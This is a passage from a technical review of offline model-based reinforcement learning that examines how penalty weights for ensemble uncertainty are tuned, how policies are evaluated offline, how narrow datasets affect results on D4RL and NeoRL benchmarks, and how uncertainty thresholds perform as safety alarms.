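| Walker2d medium-expert | 46.2 | 97.1 | Ensemble standard deviation | 0.99 | 37 | 12 |
| Average | 34.2 | 65.2 | | | | |

The average score nearly doubled, and the improvement was statistically significant on nine of the 12 datasets. The gain was about 10 points for HalfCheetah and more than 40 for each of the other two robots. The gain of almost 80 points on Walker2d's medium data is partly due to a weak baseline. Lu and colleagues' version of MOPO scored about zero there, while Yu and colleagues' own version scored 17.8.

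The Hopper medium-expert results are the clearest evidence that settings matter separately from the choice of uncertainty measure. MOPO and the tuned version both penalised the largest predicted variance, but MOPO scored 24.9 and the tuned version scored 105.8. A poor result with a given uncertainty measure is therefore weak evidence that the measure itself is poor.

But the gain can't be credited to λ alone, because the rollout length and the number of models also changed. Rollouts of 43 steps make the policy depend less on the critic, whose estimate at the end of the rollout is discounted to about 65% of its value if γ is 0.99. Some of the improvement could therefore come from easing the edge-of-reach problem rather than from using uncertainty better.

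Each uncertainty score has its own scale, so the values of λ in the table are not directly comparable across scores. Even among the six datasets that use the ensemble standard deviation, λ ranges from 0.99 to 37.28. For Walker2d, it is 5.28 on the medium data and 0.99 on the medium-expert data. A user who found a good weight for one dataset would therefore have little reason to trust it on another, even with the same robot and score.

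Each row shows one good setting, and there may be others. Lu and colleagues tried each setting with a single random seed and 300 rounds of policy training, then trained the final policies for 1,000 rounds with four seeds. Chance must have affected which of several similar settings scored highest, so the exact numbers deserve less weight than the size of the overall improvement.

The search also changes how MOPO compares with other methods. *COMBO*, which uses no uncertainty estimate, averaged 64.1 on the same datasets, far above untuned MOPO but slightly below the tuned version. MOReL averaged 64.4, though on a later version of the data that contains better behaviour for Hopper. Many of the apparent differences between methods were no larger than the difference between MOPO's own settings.

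Some settings do not appear in the papers. Lu and colleagues found that MOReL's released code uses a minimum rollout length of four steps, which the paper does not mention, as well as a different fixed penalty and a different procedure for setting the uncertainty threshold. The code also omits the paper's artificial HALT state.

### What the search was allowed to observe

The appendix on the Bayesian optimisation lists its technical settings but does not define the quantity being maximised. The conclusion strongly suggests that it was the return in the real environment, because Lu and colleagues look forward to methods that could assess an agent "without querying the environment". If so, the average of 65.2 shows what the algorithm can achieve when a simulator is available for tuning, not what an offline user should expect.

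The reported settings also contain two inconsistencies. Three of the selected values of λ (0.96, 0.21 and 0.99) are below the stated minimum of 1, so either the range or the table is wrong. The six settings listed for the Adroit hand tasks are also identical to six rows of the locomotion table, down to the second decimal place of λ, which would almost never happen with separate searches. Lu and colleagues may have reused the locomotion settings or copied the wrong rows, but they present them as settings found for Adroit. Neither problem undermines the locomotion scores, but both make the settings unreliable for reuse.

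Choosing when to stop training can also be a form of tuning. A researcher who evaluates the policy in the simulator throughout training and reports its best result has used real returns to select a policy, even if λ is fixed. Lu and colleagues avoid this by averaging results over the last ten rounds of training, and they note that the procedure in some earlier work is unclear.

### The shape of the penalty

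The ensemble standard deviation and variance rank errors almost equally well, judging by their correlations with true error. But Lu and colleagues found that variance never performed well in their Hopper experiments and did significantly better than the standard deviation on HalfCheetah. They do not publish the two sets of scores side by side, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Squaring uncertainty scores keeps their order but changes the gaps between them. In the example with three actions, the standard deviations were 0.09, 0.4 and 0.6, so the variances are about 0.008, 0.16 and 0.36. With λ = 3, the rewards penalised by variance are 2.98 for the stride, 3.02 for the sprint and 2.92 for the kick. Training therefore selects the sprint, which it would not do for any value of λ if the penalty used the standard deviation.

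This is an improvement only because the sprint was safe. If the robot would really fall while sprinting, training with the variance penalty at λ = 3 would choose the wrong action, while training with the standard deviation penalty at the same λ would choose the stride. Compared with the standard deviation, the variance penalizes moderate uncertainty less and extreme uncertainty more. Whether that helps depends on how much harm moderate errors do.

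The difference between the robots may come from whether a fall ends the episode. A small error in Hopper's tilt can determine whether it falls, which ends the episode and stops any further reward. HalfCheetah's episodes continue after it tips over, so a policy may gain more from bold actions than it loses from moderate errors. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The distribution of the scores is another possible cause. The variance has more extreme values on Hopper's imagined rollouts than on HalfCheetah's, with an excess kurtosis of 25.4 compared with 8.8. On Hopper, a λ large enough for the variance penalty to matter on ordinary steps would penalise a few others extremely heavily, while a smaller λ would leave most errors almost unpenalised.

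Among the leading scores, the largest predicted variance has the least extreme distribution. The search selected it for three datasets even though it ranks errors slightly worse than the ensemble standard deviation does. Lu and colleagues conclude that the shape of a score's distribution may matter as much as how well the score tracks error, and they suggest adding settings that control the shape. For instance, a setting could raise the standard deviation to an adjustable power, but the user would then have one more number to choose without seeing the true error.

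### The cost of real evaluations

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) object that choosing settings by running the resulting policies breaks the offline assumption and defeats the main purpose of learning offline. They add that running the policies is often infeasible, since interaction that is too dangerous or expensive during training is usually too dangerous or expensive during tuning.

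For each simulated task, Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies with different algorithms and settings, then ran each policy for 100 episodes to get a reliable estimate of its value, for a total of 25,600 episodes per task. In their robot arm tasks, an episode lasts 400 steps at 20 steps per second, or 20 seconds. On a physical arm, the same evaluation would take about 142 hours of continuous movement per task, plus the time to reset the objects between attempts. They ran their experiments only in simulation because measuring the true value of so many policies on physical systems is difficult.

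Tuning the penalty weight in the real environment takes time and requires running bad policies as well as good ones. When Li, Krause and Hutter tried three penalty weights on the real ANYmal D robot, only the middle one produced stable walking. In medical treatment, even one trial of a policy trained with a badly chosen weight could be unacceptable.

A fair comparison has to count each method's evaluation budget, the number of policies it needs to run in the real environment before choosing one. Lu and colleagues report results for several budgets.

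| Method | Policies compared in the real environment, per dataset | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO, with λ and h each set to 1 or 5 | Up to 4 | 34.2 |
| One fixed setting with automatic weighting | None | 49.0 |
| The better of two such settings | 2 | 57.8 |
| Bayesian optimisation | More than 20 | 65.2 |

The last count is a minimum based on the 20 random settings that start each search, and it assumes the search used real returns. The largest gain in the table comes from replacing MOPO's original settings with one better setting, without comparing any policies. Choosing between two policies adds almost nine points, and a full search adds seven more. On these tasks, testing only a few policies gives much of the benefit of tuning.

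The figure for two settings is slightly inflated because it uses the higher of the two reported scores on each dataset. If the two settings were equally good and each score varied by chance with a standard deviation of five points, picking the higher score would add 2.8 points on average. Scoring the chosen setting on a new run would remove this bias.

### Choosing between policies with recorded data

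Offline policy evaluation estimates a policy's return without running the policy. Paine and colleagues used a simple version called fitted Q evaluation, which trains a new critic for a finished policy.

1. Keep the policy fixed.
2. For each recorded transition, add the recorded reward to γ times the critic's value for the next state and the action the policy would take there.
3. Train the critic towards these totals, and repeat until its estimates settle.
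4. Average the critic's values over the starting states in the dataset.

A user can then rank the policies by this average and run only the best few. The estimates can be inaccurate as long as they put the policies in roughly the right order.

The method worked well for policies that stayed close to the recorded behaviour. Paine and colleagues trained some policies to imitate the recorded actions and others to imitate mainly the actions with high estimated value. For both kinds, the rank correlation between estimated and true returns was above 0.9 on most tasks. A third algorithm, D4PG, maximises the critic's estimates with nothing to keep it near the data. On the hardest tasks, where a simulated humanoid sees through a camera, the rank correlation for D4PG's policies was quite low. The critics from the original training did even worse. In extreme cases, they rated D4PG's policies the best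 when those policies were actually the worst.

In step 2, the critic values actions that may be missing from the data, so it can repeat the mistakes that offline training is trying to avoid. A small λ lets the policy stray further from the data, which makes its value harder to estimate and more likely to be overestimated. An offline comparison could therefore favour a λ that is too small, which is riskier than one that is too large. Paine and colleagues tested only model-free algorithms, so their results do not show how often this would happen with MOPO.

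A model-based test gives more encouraging results. Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, introduced a method called CBOP. It estimates the value of an action from rollouts of several lengths and combines the estimates, giving each a weight proportional to 1/σₕ², where σₕ is the standard deviation of the estimate from rollouts of length h. This standard deviation reflects disagreement among the dynamics models and among an ensemble of critics. The combined estimate has a mean μ and a variance σ² = 1/(sum of 1/σₕ²), and the critic trains towards

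μ − ψσ.

ψ is a penalty weight, like λ. Suppose one rollout length gives a value of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and another gives 120 with a standard deviation of 20. The two estimates get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so μ is 104 and σ is about 8.9. The training target, μ − ψσ, is then 99.5 with ψ = 0.5 and 59.3 with ψ = 5.

Jeong, Wang and colleagues chose ψ from four values by running the policies in the simulator, and they acknowledge that this departs from the offline premise. They then checked whether fitted Q evaluation would have led to the same choices.

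| Dataset | Best ψ by real return | Best ψ by offline evaluation | Rank correlation over the four values |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| HalfCheetah full-replay | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Walker2d medium | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Walker2d full-replay | 2 | 3 | 0.8 |

Offline evaluation chose the same ψ as evaluation in the real environment on four of the six datasets. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the mismatch would have lowered the score by only 1.9 points. On Walker2d's full-replay data, which records a policy's whole course of training, it would have lowered the score from 107.8 to 89.3. The average loss over all six datasets is 3.4 points. In both mismatches, offline evaluation chose a larger ψ than necessary, so it erred towards caution in this small test.

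With only four candidates, a correlation of 0.8 means that one pair of neighbours in the ranking swapped places, and a random ordering would score 0.8 or better one time in six. But a random ordering would very rarely do so on all six datasets, so the agreement is evidence that offline evaluation can help to choose the weight.

The test also leaves out Hopper, where MOPO had gained so much from tuning, and the random, medium-expert and expert data. Jeong, Wang and colleagues had already increased the number of critics on Hopper from 20 to 50 after the smaller ensemble did not perform well in the simulator. All four candidate values of ψ came from a sensible range, whereas a user with a new task might have to compare values that differ by a factor of 100.

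Fitted Q evaluation has its own settings, such as critic size and training length. Paine and colleagues found that training length mattered little in most cases, but they consider how to choose these settings an open problem. Offline evaluation can greatly shorten the list of policies to try, but their recommended workflow still ends with running the best few in the real environment.

### Automatic weighting

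Lu and colleagues' fixed setting avoids choosing λ for each dataset by adjusting it during training until the average penalty reaches a target, Λ:

λ × average of u = Λ.

With Λ = 1 and an average uncertainty of 0.09, λ settles at about 11. If an ensemble gave scores ten times smaller, λ would rise to about 111 and the penalties would stay the same. The rule therefore removes the problem in the first example, where the right λ depended on the scale of the uncertainty score.

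The setting that scored 49.0 combined Λ = 1 with 20-step rollouts and the standard deviation of ten models. The alternative used Λ = 0.5 and ten-step rollouts. In both cases λ started at 1, and Lu and colleagues observed that it tended to settle within the first 50 rounds of training. (The formula they print for the adjustment appears to have the wrong sign. Minimising it as written would lower λ when the average penalty is already too small, and so push it further from the target.)

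The rule uses no information about the true error. Suppose the model for one dataset has ten times the error of the model for another, and its uncertainty scores are correctly ten times higher. Automatic weighting gives both datasets the same average penalty, although the less accurate model warrants a larger one. It preserves only the differences between steps within a dataset, whereas a fixed λ would also preserve the difference between datasets.

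The user also has to choose Λ, whose effect depends on the size of the rewards. An average penalty of 1 is severe if a normal step earns 0.5 but mild if it earns 10, so a target that works on three D4RL robots may not suit a task with a different reward scale.

The fixed setting also depended on real feedback. Lu and colleagues chose long rollouts and the standard deviation based on earlier tests on Hopper and HalfCheetah, which used the simulator. Those tests did not include Walker2d, so its results could have shown whether the choices carry over to a new robot, but they report only the average for all three. Automatic weighting therefore removes online tuning for each new dataset, but the fixed setting still relies on experience with similar tasks.

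### Conformal scaling

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set an error limit, without assuming that errors are normally distributed. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) applies it to a model-free offline method. The ensemble in UNIQ estimates future return instead of the next state, but the same problem arises of choosing how cautious to be for a given amount of disagreement.

It sets aside 20% of the dataset and measures how inconsistent its value estimates are on each held-out transition:

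αᵢ = |r + γV(s′) − V(s)|,

where V is the ensemble's average estimate of future return. The 90th percentile of these errors, q, becomes the unit for measuring disagreement. If σ(s) is the standard deviation of the ensemble's estimates at a state, the scaled uncertainty is σ(s)/q. A disagreement of 0.5 becomes 0.25 on a task where q is 2, and 2.5 on a task where q is 0.2. UNIQ then makes its value estimates more cautious at states with high scaled uncertainty.

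For a new transition drawn from the same distribution as the held-out data, αᵢ will fall below q at least about 90% of the time. This guarantee applies to αᵢ rather than to disagreement, and it does not hold separately at each state, so Upadhyay describes q as a scale factor for the whole task. Like a penalty weight, a single scale factor can fully correct only estimates that are off by the same factor everywhere.

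UNIQ also keeps a manually set weight, κ. When it trains the critic, it subtracts κσ(s′) from the value of the next state, where σ(s′) is the unscaled disagreement. Upadhyay set κ to 0 for two of the nine D4RL datasets and 0.5 for the other seven. A separate test used the same κ on four datasets, with a single random seed.

| κ | HalfCheetah medium | Hopper medium | Hopper medium-replay | Walker2d medium |
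|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 |
| 0.5 | 45.4 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 |
| 1 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 |
| 2 | 44.5 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 |

The best penalty weight for Hopper's medium data was the worst for its medium-replay data. All of these runs used conformal scaling, so it did not remove the need to choose a weight for each dataset.

On Hopper's medium-replay data with κ = 1, the score was 16.1 without the scaling and 13.7 with it. *UNIQ* credits the scaling with a large improvement on this dataset, from 16.1 to 59.3, but the second figure comes from a run with κ = 0. On the other three datasets, scores at κ = 1 were between one and seven points higher with scaling, although one seed is too few to be confident of such differences.

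Upadhyay reports choosing κ from "held-out validation returns", without interacting with the environment. Those returns come from the policies that collected the data, so comparing new policies would require an offline evaluation method, such as the one Paine and colleagues tested. The UNIQ paper does not describe one. Upadhyay names automatic selection of κ as the main next step.

Conformal scaling could be adapted to a dynamics model by comparing the model's predictions with held-out next states. This would express disagreement in units of typical error and require only recorded data. The result would still apply to states like those in the dataset, whereas λ matters most when a policy leaves them. Upadhyay suggests an extension that uses a variant of conformal prediction to give more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new states. This cannot help with an action like Hopper's untested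 kick, because the dataset contains no similar case to reweight.

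## Narrow and low-diversity datasets

Records from a factory or a hospital may lack almost every alternative to current practice, because operators repeat what they know to be safe. The abstract of *NeoRL*, a benchmark that imitates such records, also attributes their narrow range to safety, since highly exploratory policies are not allowed on the real system. A policy that improves on current practice has to go outside that range, where the ensemble has very little evidence.

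### Narrow data, small data and sparse rewards

A dataset is narrow if it records few ways of behaving, so that similar states nearly always come with similar actions. Narrowness is separate from size, so a dataset of a million Hopper transitions is narrow if they all come from one gait, and a dataset of only 5,000 is not narrow if they come from fifty. Sparse reward is a property of the task rather than the dataset. The agent earns reward only when it succeeds or nearly succeeds, so most transitions contain little information about the goal.

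Benchmarks often combine these problems. D4RL's human demonstrations for the Adroit hand are few and narrow, and the tasks have sparse rewards. The expert datasets for the same tasks are much larger but still narrow.

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *NeoRL*, let researchers vary dataset size separately. They trained a policy in the simulator, saved a copy after every round, and chose groups of four copies with similar returns, at about 25%, 50% and 75% of the best return. Three copies from each group generated the training data and the fourth generated a test set. On the simulated robots, each action had a 20% chance of receiving added noise. Most datasets come in versions of 99, 999 and 9,999 trajectories. Later studies often use only one size. For example, *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 trajectories throughout, so its results cannot separate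 the effect of narrow data from that of scarce data.

### How narrow data could mislead an ensemble

Ensemble members that train on the same thin slice of behaviour may extrapolate in the same wrong way. A small invented example shows how. A machine's state is a single number s, and its true dynamics are s′ = s + a. A controller always chooses a = −0.5s, so every recorded next state is half the current one. The model is

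s′ = w₁s + w₂a,

and any weights with w₁ − 0.5w₂ = 0.5 fit the data perfectly. The true weights are (1, 1), but (0.4, −0.2) fits just as well and gets the direction of the action's effect wrong.

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, changes these weights only along the direction that the data determine. Members that start near zero all finish near (0.4, −0.2). Suppose their starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new policy tries a = 0.5 at s = 1. The true next state is 1.5. The members predict about 0.3 with a spread of 0.09, so their error of about 1.2 is 13 times the spread. Starting weights with a standard deviation of 1 would give a spread of 0.9, which is close to the error, but only by luck. If training also pulled the weights towards zero, a common way to prevent overfitting, the spread would almost vanish while the error stayed about the same.

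In this example, disagreement distinguishes the new action from the controller's own, where the spread is zero, but the size of the spread comes from the starting weights, not from the data. In *NeoRL-2*, a successor benchmark, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) warn of a related danger in industrial records, where a model trained on a feedback controller's data may learn incorrect transition relationships. Occasional random actions, like those in NeoRL's robot data, would help reveal the action's real effect.

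Nobody has measured how closely real dynamics ensembles behave like this linear one on narrow data. Ni and colleagues provide some evidence against the worst case, in which all members extrapolate alike. They trained an ensemble to predict the payoffs of two slot-machine arms from records of only one arm, and the members disagreed about ten times more on the unseen arm than on the recorded one. This disagreement indicates a lack of data but not the size of the error, because it depends only on the records, which are the same whether the unseen arm pays out 10% or 90% of the time. A large enough penalty made the policy choose the recorded arm in every case, including those where the other arm was better.

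State variables that hardly change in the dataset may also distort ensemble disagreement. Researchers often divide each variable by its standard deviation in the dataset to make different units comparable. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.001 radians for a wrist joint's angle and 2 radians per second for a finger's speed. A wrist error of 0.01 radians then counts as 10, while a finger error of 1 radian per second counts as 0.5. If a method computes disagreement in these units, a tiny discrepancy at the wrist could outweigh a serious one in the finger. This follows from the arithmetic, but how often it harms a real penalty is unknown.

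A similar problem can arise when a method divides its penalty by the penalty's average over the dataset, as Ni and colleagues did in one test. If average disagreement is very low because the data are all alike, dividing by it inflates the penalty on anything new. This is also a conjecture, because Ni and colleagues did not compare the scaling across datasets that differ only in variety.

### No data for checking the model elsewhere

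A user with narrow data has no recorded outcomes for other kinds of behaviour. Holding back part of the dataset doesn't provide them, because the held-out part is just as narrow. NeoRL's test sets come from a different policy, but one with a similar return, and Gao and colleagues split a single collection into training and validation sets.

Qin and colleagues tested MB-PPO, a simple method that trains a policy in a learned model with no uncertainty penalty, using the model with the lowest error on the test set. Its policies beat plain imitation of the recorded actions on only 15 of 51 datasets, which they attribute to model exploitation. Adding a constraint that kept the policy close to the recorded behaviour raised the count to 29. Low error on held-out data evidently did not make the model safe to optimise against. The same limitation should apply to checks of an ensemble's uncertainty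 on held-out data, although they did not test that.

Narrow data can also make fitted Q evaluation unreliable. This method compares policies offline, and it worked well for Paine and colleagues when the policies stayed close to the data. Qin and colleagues tested it on nine Walker2d datasets, ranking policies from all their algorithms together. The rank correlation with true returns averaged −0.005. The policy it ranked highest scored an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a random choice would have scored 0.43.

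Part of that failure comes from scarce data. The average correlation was −0.18 with 99 trajectories, −0.08 with 999 and 0.25 with 9,999. The ranking was still weak with 9,999 trajectories, so more records of similar behaviour did not solve the problem.

### Results on a simulated hand

Lu and colleagues tested MOPO on two of D4RL's Adroit tasks, turning a pen and hammering a nail. They compared it with their tuned version of MOPO and with CQL, a model-free method that trains the critic to give low values to actions outside the data. The table gives normalised scores.

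| Dataset | MOPO | Tuned version | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human | 6.2 | 19.0 | 37.5 |
| Pen, cloned | 5.4 | 23.0 | 39.2 |
| Pen, expert | 15.1 | 50.6 | 107.0 |
| Hammer, human | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Hammer, cloned | 0.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Hammer, expert | 6.2 | 23.3 | 86.7 |

Tuning improved MOPO on all six datasets, but CQL still scored higher on five of them and averaged 46, compared with 20 for tuned MOPO. On the sixth, the cloned hammer data, all three scores are close to zero.

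The largest gaps are on the expert datasets, so a shortage of data cannot be the main explanation. Caution about unfamiliar actions is also most useful on these datasets, because the recorded behaviour is already excellent and CQL could score well by staying close to it. A learned model offers little benefit there and gives the policy more opportunities to make mistakes.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the low scores may instead arise because the learned model does not capture the sparse rewards accurately. If the model wrongly predicts when the hand has succeeded, the policy will learn to produce the wrong outcome even if every predicted movement is correct. Lu and colleagues did not measure the error in reward or in the next state on these tasks, so the low scores are not evidence that the uncertainty estimate failed.

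A later result suggests that sparse reward may not be a complete explanation. Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, also learns the reward from data, and it scored 91.3 on the cloned pen dataset, the best published result at the time. NEUBAY used a later version of the data and a different training procedure, so its score is not directly comparable with the tuned MOPO's 23.0, but it shows that a learned model can support good behaviour on this task. Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY lowered its average score over three Adroit datasets from 42.2 to between 33.7 and 38.1, depending on the penalty weight.

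### *COMBO*'s case against uncertainty estimates

The only direct evidence in *COMBO* against uncertainty estimates is the poor linear fit on the jumping HalfCheetah and angled Ant tasks. *COMBO* gives no correlation coefficient for this fit. The data for both tasks include everything recorded over a million steps of training, from early failures to fast running, so they are quite varied. The experiment therefore tests generalisation to a new task rather than the effect of narrow data.

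*COMBO*'s experiments with camera images are more relevant. They compare COMBO with LOMPO, which penalises disagreement in latent space, and with a similar latent method that has no penalty. The four Walker datasets contain 200 trajectories each. Results are normalised scores for Walker and success rates for a task in which a robot arm has to open a door.

| Dataset | COMBO | LOMPO | No penalty |
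|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-replay | 69.2 | 66.9 | 59.8 |
| Walker, medium | 57.7 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 76.4 | 78.9 | 47.3 |
| Walker, expert | 61.1 | 55.6 | 13.2 |
| Door, medium-expert | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Door, expert | 96.7% | 0% | 0% |

LOMPO always opened the door when trained on a mixture of expert and weaker behaviour, but never when trained on expert behaviour alone. COMBO nearly always succeeded on the same expert data with the same type of latent model, so the model was probably good enough for the task. This is the paper's best support for the view that a disagreement penalty can fail on narrow data.

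On the Walker task, by contrast, the penalty helped most on the expert data, raising the score from 13.2 to 55.6. It made no useful difference on the medium data, which also come from one level of skill. It is hard to say why the Walker and door results differ, because the experiments used only three random seeds and did not measure latent error. LOMPO's failure on the door task could come from ensemble disagreement that predicts model error poorly, an unsuitable penalty weight, or a critic that overestimates the value of unfamiliar states.

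COMBO also needed more caution on narrow data. Its weight β controls how strongly training lowers the critic's estimates for imagined actions. A selection rule that uses only recorded data chose β = 5 for the medium and medium-expert datasets of Hopper and Walker2d, but 0.5 for their random and medium-replay datasets. It chose 0.5 for every HalfCheetah dataset. β does not multiply an uncertainty score, so these values are not direct evidence about λ, but they suggest that the caution that suits varied data may be too low for narrow data.

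### Conservative data from working policies

NeoRL gives a broader view of how MOPO performs on narrow data. The table shows average returns on its simulated robots. The working policy is the deterministic version of the policy that collected the data. The results for imitation and CQL use 999 trajectories. Qin and colleagues chose every method's settings by running the policies in the simulator.

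| Dataset | Working policy | Imitation | CQL | MOPO, 99 trajectories | MOPO, 999 | MOPO, 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah low | 3,195 | 3,200 | 4,457 | 5,059 | 4,760 | 4,971 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 6,027 | 6,077 | 6,580 | 7,182 | 7,958 | 6,943 |
| HalfCheetah high | 9,020 | 9,136 | 9,346 | 2,740 | 2,857 | 1,335 |
| Hopper low | 508 | 514 | 551 | 170 | 1,017 | 150 |
| Hopper medium | 1,530 | 1,528 | 2,766 | 16 | 20 | 180 |
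| Hopper high | 2,294 | 2,354 | 2,874 | 129 | 261 | 201 |
| Walker2d low | 1,572 | 1,433 | 2,015 | 705 | 381 | 836 |
| Walker2d medium | 2,547 | 2,507 | 2,977 | 1,760 | 731 | 686 |
| Walker2d high | 3,550 | 3,593 | 3,950 | 979 | 994 | 99 |

MOPO clearly beat the working policy on HalfCheetah's low and medium datasets but fell far below it on the high dataset. On Hopper and Walker2d, it usually did worse than imitation. Across all 51 datasets, which also cover industrial control, share trading and energy management, MOPO beat imitation on 13, while CQL beat imitation on 43. Eleven of MOPO's 13 wins were on HalfCheetah and share trading.

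MOPO's return was lower with 9,999 trajectories than with 99 in six of the nine rows. This is good evidence that scarce data were not the main problem, but narrowness is only one of the remaining explanations. Qin and colleagues suggest that better policies produce less diverse data, which may bias the learned model, but they did not measure the diversity of the datasets or the model's error on the states that MOPO's policies visited. They also note that MOPO may need more tuning.

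The critic is another plausible cause. NeoRL's results on the low and medium datasets match what Sims and colleagues found with a perfect model, where failures occurred on Hopper and Walker2d but mostly not on HalfCheetah. The collapse on HalfCheetah's high dataset fits that pattern less well, so that dataset would be a good place to measure model error directly.

Newer model-based methods do much better on these robots, so narrow data do not rule out using a learned model. Ni and colleagues report average normalised scores of 73.3 for VIPO and 64.7 for NEUBAY. The table's returns with 999 trajectories correspond to averages of about 23 for MOPO and 59 for CQL, although the normalisation may differ slightly.

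Ni and colleagues also varied the penalty in NEUBAY, which makes it possible to compare NeoRL with the more varied D4RL datasets.

| Penalty weight λ | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

Small penalties lowered scores by three to five points on NeoRL and hardly at all on D4RL, but the largest penalty lowered them by about 22 points on both. If narrow data make the penalty less useful, the effect in this comparison is small.

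### NeoRL-2 and AntMaze

Gao and colleagues made the data more restrictive in NeoRL-2. They collected it with deterministic policies and no added noise, since real records usually come from a single policy. Most of its seven tasks have 100,000 training transitions, and a nuclear fusion task has only 2,000. In one task, the data comes from a PID controller, a standard industrial feedback controller, moving two blocks joined by springs. In most tasks, the offline methods they tested did not significantly outperform the policy that collected the data.

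*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports similar results. Its new model-free method had the best result on four of the seven datasets. The strongest existing method was TD3+BC, which is also model-free and adds an imitation term to the policy's training. TD3+BC had a higher total score than two model-based methods, RAMBO and MOBILE, the latter of which penalises uncertainty.

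These results don't isolate the effect of narrow data, because NeoRL-2 deliberately includes other difficulties. In its pipeline task, water flows through 100 metres of pipe, so the effect of moving the inlet gate appears much later. If the model's input omits the earlier gate movements, every ensemble member lacks the same information, and they may agree on a wrong prediction. More varied data would not remove that error. In the fusion task, the simulator is itself a neural network trained on reactor data, so even a model that matched it perfectly would not be guaranteed to be accurate on a real reactor.

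In AntMaze, narrow data again occur together with other problems. Ni and colleagues class five of its six datasets as narrow, and they attribute NEUBAY's weak results there to limited coverage, complicated contacts between the robot and its surroundings, and sparse rewards. NEUBAY averaged 28.8 over the six datasets, compared with 64.9 for LEQ, the best model-based method. Adding an uncertainty penalty made NEUBAY perform worse in the mazes at every weight tried. This could happen even if disagreement ranked the model's errors correctly, because a penalty that discourages unfamiliar states could prevent the robot from ever reaching a distant goal.

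### The missing experiment

Nearly all of this evidence is policy scores, which also depend on the critic, the penalty weight and the reward. The most direct evidence is the correlations that Qiao and colleagues measured. They argue that an ensemble's uncertainty depends on the distribution of its training data, yet their average rank correlation for the largest pairwise difference hardly varied between D4RL's dataset types. This is evidence against a large effect of narrowness on ranking. But the dataset types differ in size and skill as well as variety, and the policies that generated the test transitions also differed.

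A cleaner experiment would change only the variety of the data.

1. Train about 30 Hopper policies with similar returns but visibly different gaits.
2. Build datasets of 200,000 transitions from 1, 3, 10 and 30 of these policies, and repeat with different selections so that one unusual gait does not decide the result.
3. Train the same type of ensemble on each dataset, with several random seeds.
4. Test every ensemble on one common set of states and actions, some near the data and some far from it, and compute the true next states in the simulator.
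5. Train a policy inside each ensemble and replay its imagined transitions as well.

Without the common test set, ρ could change because the test transitions were easier or harder to predict, even if the uncertainty estimates were no better or worse. Measuring only the error in the next state would also keep sparse rewards from affecting the comparison.

The results should include both ρ and the ratio of error to ensemble spread. If ensemble members trained on narrow data extrapolate in similar ways, this ratio should rise as the number of gaits falls, even if spread still ranks the errors well. Computing the errors in both physical and normalised units would show whether variables that barely change distort the score. Repeating the test with 20,000 and 2,000 transitions would separate the effect of narrow data from that of small data.

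Qin and colleagues' procedure already provides much of what this requires, including groups of policies with similar returns and datasets of several sizes. It would mainly need policies that reach the same return in different ways, because policies saved during a single training run may all use nearly the same gait.

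## Using learned uncertainty to stop unsafe extrapolation

An ensemble's uncertainty can trigger a safeguard during training or while the finished policy controls a machine. The requirements for the uncertainty score depend on the safeguard.

| Safeguard | What happens when uncertainty is high | What the score must provide | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | Training subtracts reward | The right scale relative to the reward | The policy exploits the model, or hardly acts at all |
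| Rollout truncation | The imagined sequence ends | A threshold that keeps its meaning as the model changes | Bad predictions enter training, or rollouts become too short |
| Stop during operation | The machine halts or a backup controller takes over | Few missed errors | The machine carries out a harmful action |
| Request for human help | A person checks or takes control | Few false alarms | The person learns to ignore the requests |

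Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. For example, RWM-U's penalty worked on a real quadruped after λ was tuned, but that did not test whether ensemble disagreement would flag a dangerous step in time for the robot to stop.

### How often an alarm is right

For the largest 1% of errors on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the best scores that Lu and colleagues tested had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.93. If the scores of good and bad steps follow normal distributions with the same variance, this AUC puts their means 2.09 standard deviations apart. A threshold that catches 90% of the bad steps then lies 1.28 standard deviations below their mean and 0.81 above the mean of the good steps. About 21% of the good steps would exceed it and cause false alarms.

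The table applies this to 10,000 steps, of which 100 are bad.

| Bad steps caught | Bad steps missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 5,890 | 1.7% |
| 90 | 10 | 2,080 | 4% |
| 50 | 50 | 180 | 21% |
| 20 | 80 | 17 | 54% |

A stricter threshold gives a higher share of correct warnings but misses more errors. Stopping the system during operation would need a threshold near the top of the table, and asking a human for help would need one near the bottom, so one threshold cannot work well for both.

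ANYmal D acts 50 times a second, so 10,000 steps would last 200 seconds. Catching 90 bad steps would mean about ten false alarms a second, and catching only 20 would still mean one every 12 seconds. False alarms would probably come in clusters, so a person would face fewer separate interruptions than these figures suggest. But if only 10 steps in 10,000 were bad and the system caught nine of them, just 0.4% of alarms would be correct.

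The normal assumption implies an average precision of about 0.30, slightly higher than the 0.25 to 0.27 that Lu and colleagues measured for the three best scores.

### What a search for the best plan does to the signal

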